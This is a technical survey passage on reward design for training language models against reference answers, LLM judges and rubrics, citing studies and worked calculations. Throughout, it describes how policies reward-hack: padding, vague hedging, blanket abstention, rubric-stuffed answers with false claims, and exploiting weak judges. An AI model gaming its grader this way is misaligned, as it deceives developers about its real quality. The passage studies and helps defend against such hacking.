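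Deleting every question on which the reference and the model's most frequent answer disagree would remove a lot of good data. If the most frequent answer is wrong on 26% of questions, the filter would delete about 240 of the 920 questions with correct references in the example, along with at most 80 with wrong ones. Three quarters of the deleted questions would have correct references, and most of those would be hard questions. The filter would also keep any wrong reference that matches the model's own wrong answer.

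A better use of disagreement is to decide which references a person should check. Gupta and Joshi report that *When Self-Belief Misleads* obtained true answers for 20% of its problems. This prevented the collapse when the problems were chosen deliberately, but not at random.

Questions that the policy never solves are also worth checking for faulty references. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) studied programming tasks, where tests take the place of a reference answer. Language models reviewed the tests for 2,001 tasks and judged that 55% of the tasks had tests that would reject valid solutions. In the original task pool, the share was 74% for tasks that the model never solved and 20% for those it sometimes solved. Based on human labels, the shares were 61% and 21%. In some cases, the task description left out something the tests required. Adding the missing requirement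 raised the model's average number of successes on the repaired tasks by 2.1 out of eight attempts. Changing the question can also fix an incomplete reference. For example, the reference "2" is incomplete if the question asks for all solutions of x² = 4, but complete if it asks for the positive solution.

Storing several reference answers per question also helps when a single reference is incomplete, but each added answer could be wrong. Zhu and Kang could accept mistakes in GPT-5 Pro's lists because they used them to remove correct answers from a set of wrong ones, so they only lost a question when an entry was false. In a training set, the judge would reward that wrong answer every time the model gave it.

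Retrieved evidence gives the judge information that the references lack. The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer contains a serious error. For other answers, it uses a short note based on Wikipedia passages. The search uses only the question, so a policy can't influence the evidence through its response, and the grader uses the same note for every response in a group.

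In a test on new answers, this grader's average error on correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. But its average error on wrong answers was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. That might make it the worse choice for reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to exploit the grader by producing wrong answers that it accepts. The study graded a fixed set of answers and did not train a policy.

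A second check of rejected responses takes less compute. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks only responses that the rules reject. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer, though its developers didn't report how often it accepts wrong answers. Such a check can recover correct answers in an unfamiliar form, but it can't correct a wrong reference if it relies on that reference too.

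According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking references is the only remedy for wrong ones that has worked. For the BIRD examples, one researcher proposed each correction, a second verified it, and a third settled any disagreements. The first two disagreed on only two of the 600 examples.

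## Partial credit and what it rewards

A reward of 0.5 can be a soft reward, which reflects the judge's confidence that the answer is right, or partial credit, which means the judge graded half of the answer as correct.

A fractional reward can reflect either the judge's uncertainty (a soft reward) or an answer that is only partly complete (partial credit). If the reference is "sodium chloride" and the response is "table salt", a judge that can't tell whether the question calls for the chemical name might give a soft reward of 0.7, although the answer is either acceptable or not. If a question asks for four causes of a war and the response names two, the partial credit is 0.5, even if the judge has no doubts. A soft reward reinforces the wrong behavior when the judge's confidence is misplaced, but partial credit can do so even when the judge makes no mistakes.

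### Rewarding the judge's confidence

Su and colleagues compute their soft reward from the probability of the judge's verdict:

- r = P(YES) if the verdict is YES
- r = 1 − P(NO) if the verdict is NO
- r = 0 if the judge outputs anything else

A YES with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.9, and a NO with a probability of 0.8 earns 0.2. If YES and NO are the only likely outputs, the reward is P(YES) in both cases. A judge that samples its verdict outputs YES with this probability, so the binary reward has the same average as the soft one but is noisier. If the judge always outputs its more likely verdict, the binary reward is P(YES) rounded to 0 or 1, so 0.55 becomes 1 and 0.45 becomes 0.

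The table compares test accuracy in percent on the multi-subject questions, as reported in the 2025 version of the paper.

| Algorithm | 7B judge, binary | 7B judge, soft | 72B judge, binary | 72B judge, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3 | 31.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 |

Soft rewards did better than binary rewards with two algorithms and the same or slightly worse with the third. In mathematics, soft and binary rewards gave results within a point of each other in every comparison. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge's soft rewards are almost binary for mathematical answers because it is nearly certain about them, while its intermediate scores for prose answers are informative.

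The gains may partly come from differences between runs. The runs with 20,000 to 100,000 questions, described earlier, probably used soft rewards, but the 2025 version labels them as binary. If the label is right, binary rewards with RLOO did better with 20,000 questions than soft rewards did with 30,000.

Soft rewards could also make a judge easier to exploit. If a wrong response raises P(YES) from 0.05 to 0.20, a rounded reward stays at 0 but a soft reward increases, so the policy can approach an exploit in small steps. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. If seven wrong responses earn 0.01 and an eighth earns 0.03, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct response would get among seven wrong ones. Su and colleagues describe normalizing over the whole batch, which keeps such differences small.

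### Whether calibration helps

A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often responses are correct, so that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a calibrated judge from their own company, FuturixAI. The judge grades without a reference answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges that have one.

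The judge estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted this estimate with a two-parameter formula, which they fitted on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps, changing only the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Judge read through next-token probabilities | 75.5 |
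| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8 |
| Comparison with the answer key | 76.9 |

The judge in the third row uses the same underlying model and adjustment, but takes its confidence from the next token, much as Su and colleagues do. During training, its probabilities were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for FuturixAI's judge. Yet the resulting policies differed by only 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +3.1), and each reward had only one run. The difference may be small partly because all eight responses were right or all were wrong in 57% of the groups, which left little for a better ranking to improve.

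Calibration can also fail on new questions. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the responses were correct.

### When a vague answer earns more

Suppose a policy can give an exact answer that is right 30% of the time, or a vague one that is always true. If the judge gives half credit for the vague answer and nothing for a wrong one, the vague answer earns 0.50 on average and the exact one 0.30. In general, a vague answer that always earns v beats an exact answer that is right with probability p whenever

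v > p

A developer could restore the incentive by also giving wrong exact answers some credit. If a wrong answer gets credit w, the exact attempt earns 0.30 + 0.70w, so w would have to exceed about 0.29. But that would also reward near-matches.

In the following group of eight, the policy answers exactly six times, with two successes, and vaguely twice.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
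|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and correct | 2 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Vague | 2 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Exact and wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.90 |

Correct answers still get the largest advantage, but the policy can't limit its exact answers to the correct ones. Its six exact attempts have an average advantage of −0.10, so the update favours vague answers.

Once vague answers dominate, the policy has trouble returning to exact ones. If seven responses are vague and one is exact, the exact one gets an advantage of +2.65 when it is correct and −2.65 when it is wrong. At 30% accuracy, its average advantage is −1.06. Exact answers become more common again only if they are right more than half the time.

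When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, giving less partial credit doesn't always weaken its effect. If one response earns 0.5 and seven earn 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165, so the advantage of the response that earned credit is 0.4375/0.165 ≈ +2.65. A score of 1 or 0.1 among seven zeros gets the same advantage. (Implementations that divide by n − 1 in the standard deviation give 2.47 in all three cases.) On questions the policy never solves, a wrong answer that is the only one to earn partial credit therefore gets as much reinforcement as a single correct answer would. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.88 for a full score, +0.44 for half credit and +0.09 for a tenth.

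Partial credit is attractive on such questions because a binary reward gives the policy no signal when every response fails. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested it on their hard problems, using group-relative advantages without the division. Answers that were correct according to the answer key scored 1. Wrong answers scored up to 0.5, depending on the share of their steps that came before the first error the judge found. Between 42% and 51% of the groups contained only wrong answers and would have given no signal under a binary reward.

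The partial credit made little measurable difference. After 50 training steps, the policy scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when it trained with the answer key alone. The credit did seem to measure real progress, though. When the starting policy resumed failed solutions just before the step the judge had flagged, it succeeded in 13.3% of attempts, compared with 6.9% when it resumed just after that step.

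A policy could exploit this scheme by adding trivial steps. If the first error is in the third of four steps, half of the steps come before it. Adding six harmless steps at the start moves the error to the ninth of ten steps and raises the share to 80%. The short experiment showed no sign of this, and the policy's test answers were slightly shorter than with the answer key alone.

### No false claims, or mostly true ones

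The reward for an answer with many claims can depend on the share that are true or require all of them to be true, and these rules create different incentives. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a response with ten claims has an expected share of 0.90 but only a 35% chance of containing no errors. Cutting it to three claims leaves the expected share at 0.90 and raises the chance of no errors to 73%. Adding ten trivial claims that are certainly true to the original ten raises the expected share to 0.95 and leaves the chance of no errors at 35%.

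*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) compared two such rewards, using retrieved web pages in place of a reference answer. One reward, VeriScore, is the share of the response's claims that the pages support. The other is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the response and the pages, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training reward | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
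|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| No contradiction | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Both rewards reduced errors, but rewarding the share of supported claims made the answers less useful. The policy wrote trivially true general statements or added correct but irrelevant information. With the binary reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

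The binary reward could also be exploited. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. "I don't know" also earned the full reward because it contradicts nothing, and the trained policy gave this answer to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA. In the earlier calculation, abstaining is a vague answer with v = 1. It has a higher expected reward than any attempt that might be wrong, so the reward alone would favour never answering. The penalty probably prevented this. A judge that only checks whether a response contradicts the reference would create the same incentive to abstain.

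The results don't show that binary rewards are always better than graded ones. When Chen and colleagues made VeriScore binary by accepting responses that scored above 0.5, the answers still became less useful. A response could then pass with many unsupported claims. In another test, the judge that checked for contradictions gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of a binary verdict, and the policy exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles. This test is more direct evidence for a binary verdict because the binary and graded rewards used the same judge model.

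### Turning a reference answer into a rubric

A rubric divides the grading of one question into a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write such lists from reference answers. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

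r = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the total deficit is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The essential criteria are the formula and the dose of 150. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the calculation steps and the patient's data. An optional criterion covers the interpretation of one laboratory value. The pitfall is recommending the full amount without mentioning the risk.

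The weights add up to 5.3. A response that correctly uses the formula, the patient's data and the laboratory value but recommends all 780 mEq at once earns 2.0/5.3 ≈ 0.38. If the judge also accepts the calculation steps, the response earns 0.51. The short answer "About 150 mEq" meets the dose criterion and avoids the pitfall, so it earns 1.9/5.3 ≈ 0.36. The dangerous answer therefore gets the higher reward, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

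Rubrics can also add requirements not in the reference. For another question, the whole reference is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The rubric has seven criteria, and the one containing this fact carries only 19% of the weight. Another criterion requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word from the question that is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 other questions.

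| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating without a reference or rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Deriving the rubric from the reference worked better than comparing the response with the reference directly. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours policies trained with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the tests. On the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, training with rubrics was only slightly better than training with direct comparison.

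In a separate comparison, removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. If so, model-written rubrics will mostly reward what a response includes and do little to penalize its errors.

### Grading each criterion

A judge can mark each criterion as true or false, or rate how well the response meets it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies with two judges and tested each policy on four sets of medical and scientific questions. A stronger model graded the tests.

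Ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since ratings would win at least 10 about 23% of the time if each comparison were an independent coin toss. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, but only three of eight with the weaker one. Many of the differences were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

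The ratings reduced the share of response pairs with identical rewards in all eight settings, so the policy could learn from more of the comparisons within a group. They didn't help by making the judge more accurate, and with gpt-oss-20b they lowered its accuracy in all four settings.

These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who gave one binary reward to the whole response. True/false verdicts on several criteria still add up to partial credit, because a response that meets criteria worth half the total weight earns 0.5.

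StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) gives a reason to avoid intermediate grades. The company trained an agent that searches for information and writes research reports. At first, its judge gave each criterion 1 if it was fully satisfied, 0.5 if partially satisfied and 0 if not satisfied. Strong models agreed less with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied" than on the other two grades.

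StepFun therefore made the verdicts binary. A report that only partly satisfies a desirable property now fails on that property, and one that partly shows an undesirable property is marked as a full violation. StepFun based this decision on disagreement between graders, which doesn't show that binary verdicts made the agent better.

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues for keeping the middle grade. He assumes that a judge has an underlying score for each criterion and passes a response if this score exceeds a cutoff. If training moves every score away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance, no pass/fail verdict changes, so a developer can't detect the shift. A middle grade adds a second cutoff, which some of the scores will cross.

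Cole created 14 such shifts from a judge's scores on two sets of questions. Pass/fail verdicts revealed none of them. With three grades, a statistical test detected shifts that stretched the scores by half in at least 96.5% of simulated trials with 1,024 responses. But he didn't find such undetectable shifts in ordinary training. Even with continuous scores, it's impossible to distinguish real improvement from a style that raises the scores on every criterion in the expected proportions.

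Cole recommends using the middle grade in the reward, but his argument only requires recording it. A developer could log three grades to monitor the judge and still reward only full satisfaction, as StepFun does.

### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains on rubrics for a long time. Their rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that a program generated from reference responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, in each field once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b).

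A panel of three stronger models graded the responses without affecting the reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

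The share can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the judge, because random errors make up more of the newly accepted criteria as real improvement slows. But with the weak judge, the training reward also kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

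Of the criteria the judge wrongly accepted, 36.0% were only partly met, as when a criterion required two facts and the response gave one. In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The judge made these errors even though its prompt required a true/false verdict and told it to consider every part of a criterion, so a strict scale doesn't prevent a judge from giving full credit for a partial answer.

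These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many such errors. The policy seems to have exploited the same kinds of error more often instead of discovering new ones.

A better judge did not solve the second problem, the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses to medical questions from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but the same models preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without it. The table shows how the ratings without the rubric changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

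| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more false claims.

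This explanation is based on a correlation, because the researchers didn't train with a rebalanced rubric. They also ran each configuration only once, and the panel consists of language models, which may share some of the judges' errors. Still, the result fits the bicarbonate example, in which a response could gain more credit for supporting details than it lost for recommending the wrong dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample responses and measure how much less likely the policy is to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing around the middle of training, close to the point where the panel's score peaked. With the strong judge, it kept narrowing to the end, even though the panel, grading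 without the rubric, preferred the starting policy. The signal can therefore show when a judge's scores no longer help the policy learn the rubric, but it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

### Choosing what to reward

Each scheme prevents some exploits but makes others possible. Some entries in the table are based on the calculations above and have not been tested directly in training.

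| Reward | What it prevents | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict on the whole answer | Credit for vague or half-right answers | Guessing, and any wrong response the judge accepts |
| Soft reward | Large jumps in reward when the judge is unsure | Wording that raises the judge's confidence |
| Partial credit for one answer | Groups without a signal on hard questions | Safe, vague answers |
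| Share of claims that are true | Full loss of reward for one error | Trivial or irrelevant truths |
| Full reward if nothing is false | Padding with true statements to offset an error | Very short answers and abstention |
| Rubric | Full credit for an answer that omits required details | Long answers that cover every criterion but contain errors |

If a question has one decisive answer, a developer can give partial credit only to responses that get it right. A vague response would then earn nothing, as would one that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate, however well it explains the calculation. "About 150 mEq" would keep its 0.36 and could earn more by adding the reasons. But the policy would again learn nothing from groups in which every response is wrong, so this rule works best on questions that the policy already answers correctly some of the time.
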